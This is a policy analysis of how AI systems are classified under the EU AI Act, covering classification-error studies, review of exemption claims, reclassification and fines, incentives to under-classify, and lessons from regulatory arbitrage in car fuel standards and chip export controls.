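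The bank's change in March 2028 makes the chatbot high-risk because Annex III covers evaluating people's creditworthiness. The Article 6(3) filter does not apply, because estimating whether a customer can repay a loan is profiling. If the chatbot only recited the bank's published lending conditions, it would not be evaluating anyone. The vendor does not have to give the bank documentation under Article 25(2), because the vendor clearly excluded this use. If the vendor had added the feature itself, it would have remained the provider and had to carry out the assessment.

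If the bank had launched the same feature on 1 November 2027, the high-risk system would have been in service before the cut-off, and the bank could run it without meeting the high-risk duties until it significantly changed the design. The spending data added in September 2028 would probably end the exemption. A public lender would have to comply by August 2030 in any case.

Broad marketing could also help the bank. If the vendor had advertised the chatbot for "any banking task" since 2026, it would have been high-risk from the start under paragraph 12. The bank could then argue that a high-risk system was already on the market before the cut-off, and that using it for credit in 2028 was not a significant design change. An authority could reply that connecting the chatbot to customer records was such a change. To settle the dates, a reviewer should check the chatbot's logs for the first time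 it told a customer whether they qualified for a loan.

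## Checking a declared class

The bank in the previous example could misjudge when its chatbot became high-risk without trying to avoid the rules. A mistake that most people would make is weak evidence of bad faith, so anyone checking a declared class should know how easily honest people misclassify systems. There is no reliable error rate yet for classification under the final AI Act, but several studies show where people and software have difficulty.

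### Practitioners with a questionnaire

Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025), in *Self-Service or Not?*, turned the Act's classification rules into an online questionnaire and tested it with 78 employees of a global company. Eleven of them each classified a real AI project while the researchers watched. The other 67 worked alone, and the software recorded which help pages they opened.

Twenty-one of those 67 reported difficulty with particular questions. Nine named the same one, which asks whether another EU law covers the product and requires a third-party assessment. To answer it, an engineer may need to know the scope and procedures of 20 product laws. The observed group also struggled with the terms "AI system" and "safety component". An engineer who knows the Machinery Regulation's definition of a safety component may apply it to the AI Act without noticing that the Act defines the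 term differently.

Other mistakes came from the way people read the questions. Several participants misclassified their systems because, when asked about prohibited practices, they considered how somebody might misuse the system instead of what they intended it for. People who are unsure may also pick an answer and move on, and the finished classification then doesn't record their doubt.

The study does not report how many classifications were correct. The 31% who reported difficulty can't be used as an error rate, because someone can misread a definition without finding it difficult. Participants opened the examples and definitions most often and got the least help from the text of the law. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore recommend an official catalogue of classified systems. The Commission's draft guidelines partly meet this recommendation. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines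 Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026), they include a non-exhaustive list of examples across sectors.

### Start-ups classified from their websites

The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* covers 628 German start-ups and 2,451 uses of AI described in their public materials. Five language models voted on the class of each use, and human reviewers checked the results. The reviewers could not classify 69 of the start-ups. Of the other 559, they put 142 (25%) in the high-risk class, placed 147 under the transparency duties alone, and found no class-specific duties for 270.

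The institute's result is compatible with the Commission's 2021 estimate that 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk, although the institute concludes that high-risk systems are more common than that. The Commission's estimate was a share of applications, whereas the institute counted start-ups and classed one as high-risk if any of its uses was. The start-ups had about four uses each. If each use had an independent 7% chance of being high-risk, 25% of companies with four uses would have at least one high-risk use. The reviewers also ignored the Article 6(3) filter, which might exempt some of the 142.

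The 69 unclassified start-ups may be more informative. One sells software that predicts how lithium-ion batteries will behave. The software could be high-risk if it performs a safety function in critical infrastructure or a regulated product, but the company's website did not include enough information to tell whether it does. A reviewer who has only public descriptions will sometimes have to leave a system unclassified.

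### Language models as classifiers

The institute's five-model vote matched the reviewers' final decision for 501 of the 559 start-ups, or 89.6%. It labelled as high-risk every start-up that the reviewers did, plus 55 others, 49 of which had no class-specific duties. The reviewers therefore rejected 28% of its high-risk labels. They saw the models' labels before deciding, which probably raised the agreement. They may also have looked less closely at start-ups that the models had labelled low-risk, so the finding that the vote missed no high-risk start-ups is hard to trust.

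Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues (2026), in *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark*, used one language model to write 339 short descriptions of AI systems, each meant to fit a given class. They then asked a smaller model, which could search the Act's text, to name each description's class. In the table, "limited" roughly means systems with transparency duties and "minimal" means everything left over. The F1 score combines the two percentages.

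| Class | Descriptions | Share the model recognised | Share of its labels that were right | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 70 | 89% | 86% | 0.87 |
| High-risk | 86 | 88% | 82% | 0.85 |
| Limited | 84 | 88% | 51% | 0.65 |
| Minimal | 99 | 29% | 97% | 0.45 |

The model put most of the minimal-risk systems in a stricter class, usually "limited". Flaws in the benchmark may explain some of this. Its limited class rests partly on Article 10, which sets data requirements for high-risk systems, and no legal experts have validated the labels. A high score would show only that one model agrees with another about the law. The test also used a single small model, so it does not show how well the strongest current models would do.

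Both tools tended to choose too strict a class. That is tolerable for an authority deciding which systems to examine, since a person will look at each one anyway. A provider that relied on such a tool might pay to meet duties it does not have. A less scrupulous provider could try several models, or reword the description, until one returned the lighter class. If a company cites a software tool to support its classification, a reviewer should ask for every result the company obtained and the description it entered each time.

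### Where classifiers disagree

The same boundaries were hard to apply before the Act was final. For appliedAI's *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023), staff classified 106 business uses of AI in a desk review, using the drafts then under negotiation. They found 19 high-risk, 44 low-risk and one possibly prohibited, and could not classify the other 42. Lawmakers have since changed the rules, and the appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risk Classification Database* notes that the 2023 analysis did not consider the filter, so the 40% share of unclear cases applies only to the drafts.

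Most of the doubt concerned critical infrastructure, employment, law enforcement and product safety. The 2023 study asked, for example, whether AI with a safety-critical function stops being a safety component if a backup prevents harm when it fails. The later studies add similar cases in which one missing fact decides the class:

| System | Fact that decides the class |
|---|---|
| Software that predicts when equipment needs maintenance | Whether the equipment is, say, a factory machine or part of critical infrastructure, and whether a failure could endanger anyone |
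| Software that plans staff shifts | Whether it uses information about individual employees |
| An agent that scans the news | Whether it writes summaries or only finds articles |

By contrast, nine of the ten human-resources tools in the 2023 study were clearly high-risk. An honest classification mistake is therefore more believable from a company that makes maintenance software than from one that makes software for ranking job applicants.

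### Reviewing a shift planner

Suppose a vendor sells shops a program that draws up weekly staff rotas. Annex III covers AI that allocates tasks based on workers' individual behaviour or personal traits. The vendor has registered the program as exempt, on the ground that it performs a narrow procedural task, and gives its purpose as "filling shifts from forecasts of customer numbers". A reviewer could check this as follows:

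1. Save dated copies of the vendor's website, product videos and help pages before contacting anyone, because the vendor can edit them in an afternoon. Here the website promises to "put your best sellers on your busiest hours".
2. Compare this with the EU database. The entry mentions forecasts but nothing about how well anyone sells.
3. Ask a customer for the contract and set-up instructions. A list of required data includes each employee's hourly sales, which a forecast of customer numbers would not need.
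4. Ask the vendor for the written assessment, and check its date and the version it describes. If it does not mention the sales data, it leaves out the fact that matters most.
5. Test the program. Take two employees with the same contract and availability, swap their sales records and generate the rota again. If the better shifts follow the sales records, the program allocates work by individual performance.
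6. Apply the claimed exception to what the program does. Judging employees by their sales is not a narrow procedural task, and it is also profiling, which rules out the exemption.
7. Put the findings to the vendor, which may have an innocent explanation, such as an optional feature that the customer switched on against the instructions.

If swapping the records changes nothing, the vendor may simply have exaggerated to its customers. Promotional claims still count towards a system's intended purpose, so the vendor would at least have to withdraw the claim.

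Not everyone can take every step. A shop can make access to the assessment a condition of buying the program. A journalist can compare the website with the database but cannot make the vendor answer. For police, migration and border systems, only the Commission and national authorities can see the database entries, according to the text of the Act on Springlex. The entry for an exempted system in these areas also omits item 6 in the list reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex II*, the condition the provider relies on, so an authority has to request the assessment to learn which exception a police supplier claims.

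Providers may also defend a lighter class by citing a low risk figure. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* describes "risk hacking", in which a provider chooses the measure of risk that suits it. For example, a tool that wrongly rejects one applicant in 100,000 has an 86% chance of wrongly rejecting at least one person a year if it handles 200,000 applications in that time, and the provider could report only the first figure because it sounds harmless. A provider can also report a harm rate of zero after running few tests. If it saw no failures in 300 tests, the true failure rate could still be about 1%. The reviewer should ask what the provider counted, over what period, and how many cases it examined.

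### Reclassification under Article 80

According to the European Commission's *Article 80* page, a market surveillance authority must evaluate a system exempted under Article 6(3) if it has "sufficient reason" to think the system is high-risk. If the authority finds that it is, it orders the provider to comply and can set a deadline. The provider must correct every copy it has made available anywhere in the EU. If the system is used outside the authority's own country, the authority must inform the Commission and the other member states.

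The provider faces a fine if it misses the deadline or if the authority establishes that it misclassified the system "in order to circumvent" the high-risk requirements. In the second case, the provider can be fined even if it then complies on time.

This treats honest mistakes fairly, but it makes the fine depend on the provider's motive. The shift planner's vendor could admit that its classification was wrong, say that it had misunderstood the word "procedural", and comply. To fine the vendor, the authority would need evidence that it misclassified the system on purpose, such as an email comparing the cost of the two classes, or an old version of the assessment that mentioned the sales data. Renaming a feature shortly before writing the assessment would also be suspicious.

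An authority might try to avoid the question of motive by fining the vendor under Article 99 for breaching its high-risk duties, which it had all along if its system was high-risk. Article 99 treats intention as only one factor in deciding whether to impose a fine and how large it should be. But this approach would leave the condition in Article 80 with almost no effect, so a court might well reject it.

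The procedure also has a gap for providers that claim their product was never in Annex III. Its first paragraph covers systems that the provider classified as not high-risk under Article 6(3), an exception these providers have not used. An authority could cite the article's heading to support a wider reading, since it refers to systems classified as non-high-risk "in application of Annex III". Otherwise the authority would have to rely on its general powers.

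Article 80 has applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 80* page. The exemptions that authorities check under this procedure do not start until December 2027, so there are no cases yet.

### Fines under Article 99

Member states write the detailed penalty rules, within maximums set by the Act. The highest, according to *Chapter XII* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, for prohibited practices. *Article 99* sets a maximum of €15 million or 3% for breaches of most other duties, including those of high-risk providers. This maximum probably applies to deliberate misclassification, though Article 80 does not specify one.

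The maximum fine is the higher of the two amounts for a large company and the lower for a small or medium-sized enterprise. In 2026 the European Union extended the lower maximum to somewhat larger "small mid-caps", except for prohibited practices. A company with a turnover of €1 billion could therefore be fined up to €30 million for breaching high-risk duties, and a start-up with a turnover of €5 million up to €150,000.

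A separate fine, for giving an authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request, may be easier to impose. Article 99 sets it at up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover and does not require an intention to circumvent anything. If the shift planner's vendor handed over an assessment falsely stating that the program used no data about individual employees, the authority could arguably fine it for that statement alone. A mistaken legal opinion, such as calling the task "procedural", would be harder to punish under this provision.

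The breaches that carry the €15 million maximum fine do not include failing to document or register an exemption. Fines for that failure may therefore depend on national law, unless the AI Office supervises the system.

### National authorities and the AI Office

National authorities check most AI systems. Under the 2026 amendment, the Commission's AI Office is solely responsible for systems whose provider, or another company in the same corporate group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and for systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. Exceptions to the first category include regulated products, critical infrastructure, courts and some systems supplied by police, border authorities and financial institutions.

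| System | Who checks its class |
|---|---|
| A start-up's hiring tool built on another company's model | National authority |
| A model developer's hiring tool built on its own model | AI Office |
| A job-matching feature on a very large online platform | AI Office |
| A medical device whose manufacturer also developed the general-purpose model | National authority |

National authorities still supervise employers that only use an AI system within the AI Office's remit. If a national authority suspects the system's provider, it must send the AI Office a reasoned request, and the Office has up to four months to say whether it will act.

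The European Union gave the AI Office the power to inspect the business premises in the EU of companies that provide these systems, question their staff and order them to keep documents, which would help to establish why a company chose a class. The office can fine a company for breaching any applicable provision, including those not listed in Article 99, and recover the cost of an investigation that finds a breach. It can enforce its decisions with daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. Its powers lapse after five years, but for a continuing breach the period starts only when the breach ends.

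A company can change its supervisor without changing its product much. If a model developer rebuilt its hiring tool on a competitor's model, supervision of the tool would normally move to a national authority. Setting up a subsidiary would not change the supervisor, because the rule covers companies in the same group. Few companies would switch models just to change supervisors, but a reviewer should check which model the system uses before deciding where to send a complaint.

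### Readiness in 2026

National authorities are behind schedule, which was one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. The European Union's 2026 amendment requires the AI Office to have "adequate resources", but it does not specify a number of posts and leaves funding to the normal budget procedure. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, but that unit works on models, not companies' exemptions.

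A rough calculation shows what adequate resources for the filter might mean. Suppose providers in one country register 5,000 exempted systems, and the authority wants each to have a 29% chance of a thorough check within five years. It would have to check about 6.6% of them, or 330, every year. If one official can complete 15 checks a year, the authority would need 22 officials working only on these checks.

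A check can still miss violations. New York City's department found one violation among companies where state auditors found at least 17 potential ones. The appliedAI Institute for Europe urges German authorities to build technical and legal expertise, and to fine companies that made a good-faith effort only as a last resort. Such leniency is reasonable while the rules are new, but authorities that rarely fine anyone will depend heavily on companies' willingness to comply.

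### When under-classifying pays

Suppose a provider that cares only about money is deciding whether to put a high-risk system in a lighter class. Compliance costs C. If the provider under-classifies the system, it pays nothing unless an authority finds out, in which case it must pay both C and a fine F.

With a probability of detection p, under-classifying costs p × (C + F) on average, while complying costs C for certain. Under-classifying is therefore cheaper when:

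p < C / (C + F)

The table shows this threshold for several companies. The first two rows use a hypothetical fine of €1 million, and the others use the maximum fine for each company's turnover.

| Company | Compliance cost C | Fine F | Under-classifying pays if detection is less likely than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low compliance cost | €40,000 | €1 million | 3.8% |
| High compliance cost | €400,000 | €1 million | 29% |
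| Start-up with €5 million turnover, low estimate | €216,000 | €150,000 | 59% |
| The same start-up, high estimate | €319,000 | €150,000 | 68% |
| Company with €1 billion turnover | €400,000 | €30 million | 1.3% |

The maximum fine should deter the large company even if authorities find few violations. The start-up's fine has a lower cap, meant to protect small companies, which makes it smaller than the cost of compliance. An authority would have to catch well over half of the small companies that misclassify their systems to make declaring the correct class cheaper.

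The result is worse if the authority has to prove that the provider intended to circumvent the rules. Let q be the chance that it can prove this once it has found the error. The average fine falls to q × F, and the threshold becomes C / (C + qF). In the second row, if the authority can prove intention in a quarter of cases, the threshold rises from 29% to 62%. If it can never prove intention, the provider loses nothing in this model by waiting to be caught and then complying.

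### Where the cost estimates come from

The start-up's compliance cost figures come from a 2021 study by Renda and others for the Commission's impact assessment. As the appliedAI Institute for Europe quotes it, a company with 50 employees would pay €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year for one product.

The widely quoted €400,000 figure seems to have the same origin. The study's estimate for a new quality management system was up to €330,000, plus about €71,000 a year for maintenance, or roughly €400,000 together. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, popularised the total in July 2021 as the possible cost to a small business. In September 2021, some of the study's researchers objected that the highest figures, including the 17% addition to development costs, apply only to companies that start with none of the required practices in place.

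These estimates predate the final Act and its simpler procedures for small companies, and they include one-time costs. A medical device manufacturer that already has a quality management system would spend much less on its next product, so its C could be closer to the first row of the table than the second. The incentive to under-classify is probably strongest for a small company with its first high-risk product.

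### What the calculation leaves out

Several omissions make under-classifying look better than it is. A company that is caught may have to rebuild a finished product, which can cost more than designing it correctly. It may also lose customers or face claims from people its system harmed. Buyers such as banks and hospitals may refuse a product without proper documentation, so a company that declares the lighter class may lose sales from the start. Many managers will obey the law even when breaking it would be cheaper.

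Other omissions have the opposite effect. The table uses maximum fines for the start-up and the large company, but authorities must consider the gravity and duration of a breach and will often impose less. A company that escapes detection for three years also saves three years of maintenance costs, which it never has to pay back.

The strict class may put off customers. In 2023, appliedAI said vendors had reported that companies were very reluctant to use AI that might be high-risk. If a provider with compliance costs of €400,000 also expected to lose €600,000 in profit, its total cost would be €1 million, and with a fine of the same size the threshold would be 50%. Investors have shown little sign of this reluctance so far. The German high-risk start-ups had raised €7.2 million on average and the low-risk ones €5.7 million, but a few very large investments dominate both averages, and the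 high-risk duties do not apply yet.

The model also assumes the same chance of detection for everyone, though it is probably lower for a provider that never registers its product. Such a provider is most likely to be exposed by someone who knows the product, such as a competitor that paid for compliance, a former employee, or a shop worker who wonders why the best shifts always go to the same people.

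## Designing class boundaries that are harder to exploit

Authorities will never find every misclassified system, so rulemakers should also draw boundaries that companies gain little by exploiting. Legislators have faced this problem in other fields for decades, and economists have measured how companies respond to such boundaries.

### Japanese cars at the weight steps

Japan sets easier fuel-economy targets for heavier cars. The targets fall in steps, so a car just below a step can qualify for an easier target by gaining a few kilograms. Ito and Sallee (2014), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, examined the new cars sold in Japan from 2001 to 2013, which came in 1,100 to 1,700 versions a year. They sorted the versions into 10-kilogram bands and found more than twice as many in the bands at the steps as in the surrounding ones. When new standards moved the steps in 2009, the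 clusters moved too, so they are very unlikely to be a coincidence.

To estimate the size of the effect, they fitted a smooth curve to the bands away from the steps and counted the cars in excess of that curve at each step. They concluded that manufacturers had added an average of 110 kilograms to 10% of the cars. Heavier cars burn more fuel and are more dangerous to people outside them. By a rough estimate, the extra weight cost society about $1 billion a year.

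In Japan, duties are lighter above each cut-off. Where they are lighter below it, some businesses stay small. Ito and Sallee cite evidence that livestock farms shrank to avoid stricter federal rules, and weaker evidence that companies did so to avoid the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an American law on financial reporting. A study of the Clean Air Act found no sign that firms changed their size, but it did find that they chose counties with lighter regulation.

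A regulator could look for similar clusters just below 10^25 operations, but the Japanese study had more than 17,000 observations. With only a few dozen AI models, a cluster could easily occur by chance, so the regulator would have to examine each model near the threshold.

### Chips designed for the American export limits

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. A chip came under the main control only if it reached limits on both processing performance and interconnect speed, the rate at which it exchanges data with other chips. HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports* gives the interconnect limit as 600 gigabytes per second, which Nvidia's A100 chip reached. Within about a month, Nvidia was offering China the A800, a version of the A100 with a slower interconnect. It later did the same with the faster H100,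 creating the H800.

The law firm Simpson Thacher (2023) notes that these changes left peak processing performance intact. The changes were also legal. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new cut-down A800 GPU created because of US export controls* quotes Nvidia as saying that the A800 met the government's "clear test" and could not be programmed to exceed it.

The export controls were meant to limit China's ability to train AI for military use. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency responsible for them, concluded in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that some chips outside the limits offered "nearly comparable" training capability, which implies that Nvidia had engaged in category arbitrage.

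The bureau rewrote the limits in October 2023. It dropped interconnect speed and kept total processing performance, which is roughly a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each value. It added performance density, which is that total divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. For data-centre chips going to China, the new limits were:

| Total processing performance | Performance density | Treatment |
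|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence needed, usually refused |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence needed, usually refused |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Exporter notifies the bureau, which has 25 days to object |
| 1,600 to 4,800 | 3.2 to 5.92 | Exporter notifies the bureau, which has 25 days to object |
| Lower | Lower | No licence needed under this control |

The density limit was meant to stop buyers from replacing one powerful chip with several small ones. According to Export Compliance Daily, officials said it would capture the A800 and H800. But dropping the interconnect condition would have been enough to capture both chips, since their processing performance was still above the old limit.

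Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a processing performance of about 2,370 and a density of about 2.9, just below the limits for notification. The United States began requiring a licence for it in April 2025.

### Precise rules and open standards

The chip limits are precise rules that anyone can apply with a specification sheet. The bureau could instead have used an open standard, such as "chips useful for training advanced military AI", and left officials to judge each product. Nvidia could then not have known in advance how far to slow a chip to escape the controls, but companies that weren't trying to avoid them would also have been unsure whether their chips were covered.

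Precise rules are easy to apply. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, describes training compute as relatively easy to define, measure and verify. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) calls compute thresholds simple and clean but imprecise. It quotes the California governor's 2024 veto of SB 1047, a bill with such a threshold. The governor presented the choice as between counting computations and evaluating a system's actual risks.

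Open-ended standards let an authority disregard sham features. The tariff's open-ended wording let appeal judges discount Ford's temporary seats, though a lower court had disagreed. Such standards can also cover far more than their drafters meant. A Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required risk plans for AI decisions with a "material impact" on access to jobs and services. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that this requirement could have applied to posting a job advertisement on social media, because an algorithm determines who sees it.

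The choice between a precise rule and a standard depends partly on how many systems there are to classify. Suppose a precise rule costs €2 million to develop and €1,000 to apply to each system, while a standard costs €200,000 to develop and €20,000 to apply. The rule is cheaper overall once there are more than about 95 systems. On these figures, a precise rule would be cheaper for hiring tools, which may number in the thousands, and a standard would be cheaper for the few dozen most advanced models.

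A drafter can also use a rule to select systems and a standard to judge them. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends using training compute as a filter that triggers further scrutiny, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) advises against using compute alone. But a model that avoids the filter is never judged by the standard, so the filter has to be set low enough to catch some models that turn out to be harmless.

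### Adding criteria or smoothing the jump

A second criterion can strengthen or weaken a boundary, depending on how the drafter combines it with the first. The 2022 chip control applied only to chips that reached both limits, so Nvidia needed to get below only one and could choose the easier one. If reaching either limit had triggered the control, Nvidia would have had to get below both. California's heaviest duties for frontier developers have the same weakness, since they apply only to companies that exceed both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold.

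Rules that join criteria with "or" cover more harmless products. In its analysis of the 2023 rules, CSET suggests that officials wanted to lower the performance limit to 1,600, but that this change alone would have covered discontinued data-centre chips and gaming chips. The bureau therefore added the density test and applied lighter rules to chips not "designed or marketed" for data centres.

That last condition depends partly on the company's marketing, so the bureau limited what a company could gain through marketing. A gaming chip with a performance of 4,800 or more still requires notification, however the company markets it. Drafters of AI rules could likewise let a provider's stated purpose qualify a system for a lighter class only if the system is below a certain level of capability.

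Gradual duties reduce the reward for crossing any one boundary. If moving to a lighter class saves €400,000, a manoeuvre that costs €150,000 is worth trying. If the drafter splits the duties into four steps worth €100,000 each, the same manoeuvre loses money unless it moves the system down at least two steps. The notification tier for chips is one such step. However, each additional step needs a definition and can lead to disputes.

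Smaller steps may not end the clustering. Japan's new standard had weight steps about 120 kilograms wide instead of 250, and manufacturers still aimed for their edges. Since 2012, the United States has used a smooth curve that sets easier fuel-economy targets for cars with a larger "footprint", the area between the wheels. The curve leaves no single point to aim for, but according to Ito and Sallee it still rewards manufacturers for making a car slightly larger. A curve also requires something measurable. A law could require more testing as training compute increases, but it would be hard to measure how far a tool is intended for recruitment.

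### Strict defaults and outside classifiers

Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that rules triggered by dangerous properties would give developers a reason not to look for those properties. A strict default, such as the AI Act's presumption for large models, addresses this problem because a developer that runs no tests stays in the strict class.

A strict default burdens developers of harmless systems, who have to prove their systems are harmless even when that is obvious, and the officials who review their evidence. If 5,000 providers each submitted a case that took two days to review, the authority would need about 45 reviewers for a year. Developers would also choose which evidence to submit. A strict default therefore works best when the class is small, its members can afford to produce good evidence, and the authority can run its own tests.

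Having an outside party classify a system takes the decision away from the company that profits from it. Yew and colleagues suggest that the EU consider requiring independent risk assessments, but note that the Act limits outside assessment for now because certifiers lack experience.

The U.S. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for chips such as Nvidia's H200 with case-by-case review. According to a bureau press release (2026), one condition is independent testing in the United States to verify the chip's performance and security.

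Deciding whether software "materially influences" a hiring decision takes much more judgement than measuring a chip's speed, so two honest assessors may disagree, and a company that chooses its own assessor can look for a lenient one. Legislators could prevent this by having the authority assign assessors, or by making companies disclose every assessor they have approached.

### Anti-circumvention clauses and updates

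A general anti-circumvention clause lets an authority ignore any arrangement whose main purpose is to get a system into a class with lighter rules. It can cover tactics that the drafters did not foresee, but honest companies may not know which ordinary design choices it covers.

The bureau's 2022 rule had a similar problem with broad wording. It extended the controls to items elsewhere on the export list that matched the restricted chips' performance. Companies objected that this catch-all was confusing and perhaps impossible to apply, and one commenter warned that companies unfamiliar with the rule's details might stop legitimate exports out of caution. The bureau replaced the catch-all with additions to nine named categories.

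Narrower clauses are easier to follow. Under the chip rules, a manufacturer must add up the performance of all the chips on a circuit board, so it cannot avoid the rules by splitting one large chip into several. Since 2023, exporters have also needed a licence to sell restricted chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary anywhere in the world. But each clause blocks only the workaround it describes. CSET pointed out that Chinese companies could still rent the same chips from foreign cloud providers.

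A general clause is probably most useful as a backstop, combined with advance rulings. Exporters can already ask the bureau to classify a product before they ship it. If a provider of AI software could do the same, and described its product fully, the ruling would protect it from the clause. The provider should lose this protection if it later changes the product. The authority would need enough staff to answer quickly.

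Regular updates let drafters correct a boundary after companies have found its weaknesses. The Rhodium Group's *All In US Places a Big Bet with October 17 Controls* (2023) credits the bureau with recognising that its first chip limits were imperfect and revising them within a year. But Nvidia offered the A800 only about a month after those first limits, so an agency that updates its rules yearly will often lag behind the companies it regulates.

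Advance notice of an update also gives companies time to act before it takes effect. The bureau rejected a six-month delay for its 2022 rule because Chinese buyers could have used the time to stockpile equipment. But companies complained that the short notice had caused confusion.

An update can loosen a rule as well as tighten it. According to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), the case-by-case review introduced in January 2026 is open to chips with a processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. That performance limit is more than four times the level at which officials previously presumed denial. Loosening the limit may be sensible as chips improve, but it gives companies a reason to lobby whenever the rule is reviewed.

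American agencies may also lack the power to make large changes on their own. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* discusses recent doctrines that limit agency authority. One is the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress to make decisions of great importance. A legislature that wants updates should specify who makes them, how often and on what evidence.

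### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that, for the most advanced AI, a law's duties should depend mainly on the developer instead of the model. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one.

They argue that model thresholds go out of date quickly. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that reasons before it answers. It outperformed many leading models at coding and mathematics, although its training compute was almost certainly below SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations. Drafters would also have to decide whether to count failed training runs and whether to cover models designed using a regulated model, and developers could exploit any answer they chose. A company's spending changes more slowly, and legislators can follow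 it without technical training.

Some dangers also don't come from any single model. A foreign government could steal a secret training method, an employee could sabotage safety systems, or dozens of small models could work together. Duties on the company can cover its security and staff vetting. The company could also report regularly on everything it trains, stores or deploys, so nobody would have to decide whether an update had created a new model. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare this to banking, where American law largely regulates the institution because a failure in its processes can quickly make a safe product risky.

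*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* objects that company thresholds may catch large firms in other industries that are only exploring AI. This is a good argument against a test based on total revenue, but a weaker one against the $1 billion test, which counts only spending on AI development.

A more serious objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to developers who spend much less. If training a model with 10^26 operations costs $140 million, as estimated earlier, a laboratory could train seven in a year and still spend less than $1 billion on computing. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the leading companies would still pose distinctive risks, but concede that they do not have a very good answer for risky systems behind the frontier.

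A company might also try to divide its spending among several legal entities. Courts and regulators already have ways to treat such entities as one, and attempts would be easy to notice among so few companies. This reasoning is convincing for subsidiaries but, as with revenue tests, less so for an independent laboratory that a large company finances. A developer might also record spending on research computing as a cost of serving customers.

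Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a law could combine company and model triggers. If meeting either trigger were enough, the law would cover both a large developer with an unusually efficient model and a small one with a very large training run. Neither trigger would help with hiring tools, since software from a company of any size can wrongly reject an applicant.

### Telling useful avoidance from arbitrage

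Some companies that move to a lighter class do what lawmakers wanted. Yew and colleagues acknowledge that exploitable loopholes can lead to socially beneficial innovation. More often, a company drops a feature that isn't worth the cost of compliance.

Suppose a health insurer's assistant answers questions about policies and sets each customer's price from their medical history. Annex III lists this kind of pricing as a high-risk use. If the insurer removes the pricing function and returns to a published price list, the assistant can no longer overcharge anyone because of an error about their health, even if the insurer made the change only to save money. If the insurer instead renames the price an "indicative range" and staff copy the top figure into the contract, customers face the same risk as before.

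A drafter or reviewer can tell arbitrage from real improvement by measuring the harm the class is meant to prevent, in normal use before and after the change. If the assistant wrongly overcharged 60 customers in 1,000 before the change and 58 after it, the insurer has engaged in arbitrage. If the figure falls to 2, and that is normal for products in the lighter class, the insurer has earned the lighter duties. A fall to 25 is a real improvement but not enough for the lighter class, though the insurer could be given somewhat lighter duties if the rules allow gradual ones.

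The comparison should include harm that the change moves elsewhere. The insurer might buy a separate pricing tool from another vendor, in which case that tool belongs in the strict class. The change may also cause a different kind of harm, as when Japanese manufacturers made their cars heavier.

Nvidia's chips show that being just below a limit does not prove arbitrage. The A800 kept nearly all of the A100's value for training, so it fails the test. The H20 had only about 15% of the H100's processing performance, which made each chip much less useful for training. But it also had fast memory, which made it well suited to running finished models. Whether the H20 passes depends on whether the controls were also meant to limit that use.

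Drafters can apply the same test before a law is final by listing the ways a company could avoid the strict class and estimating what each would cost. If the cheapest way is to have an employee click "confirm", the drafters should redraw the boundary. If the cheapest way is to fit a gas boiler with an independent safety cut-off, companies that avoid the strict class will make their boilers safer.
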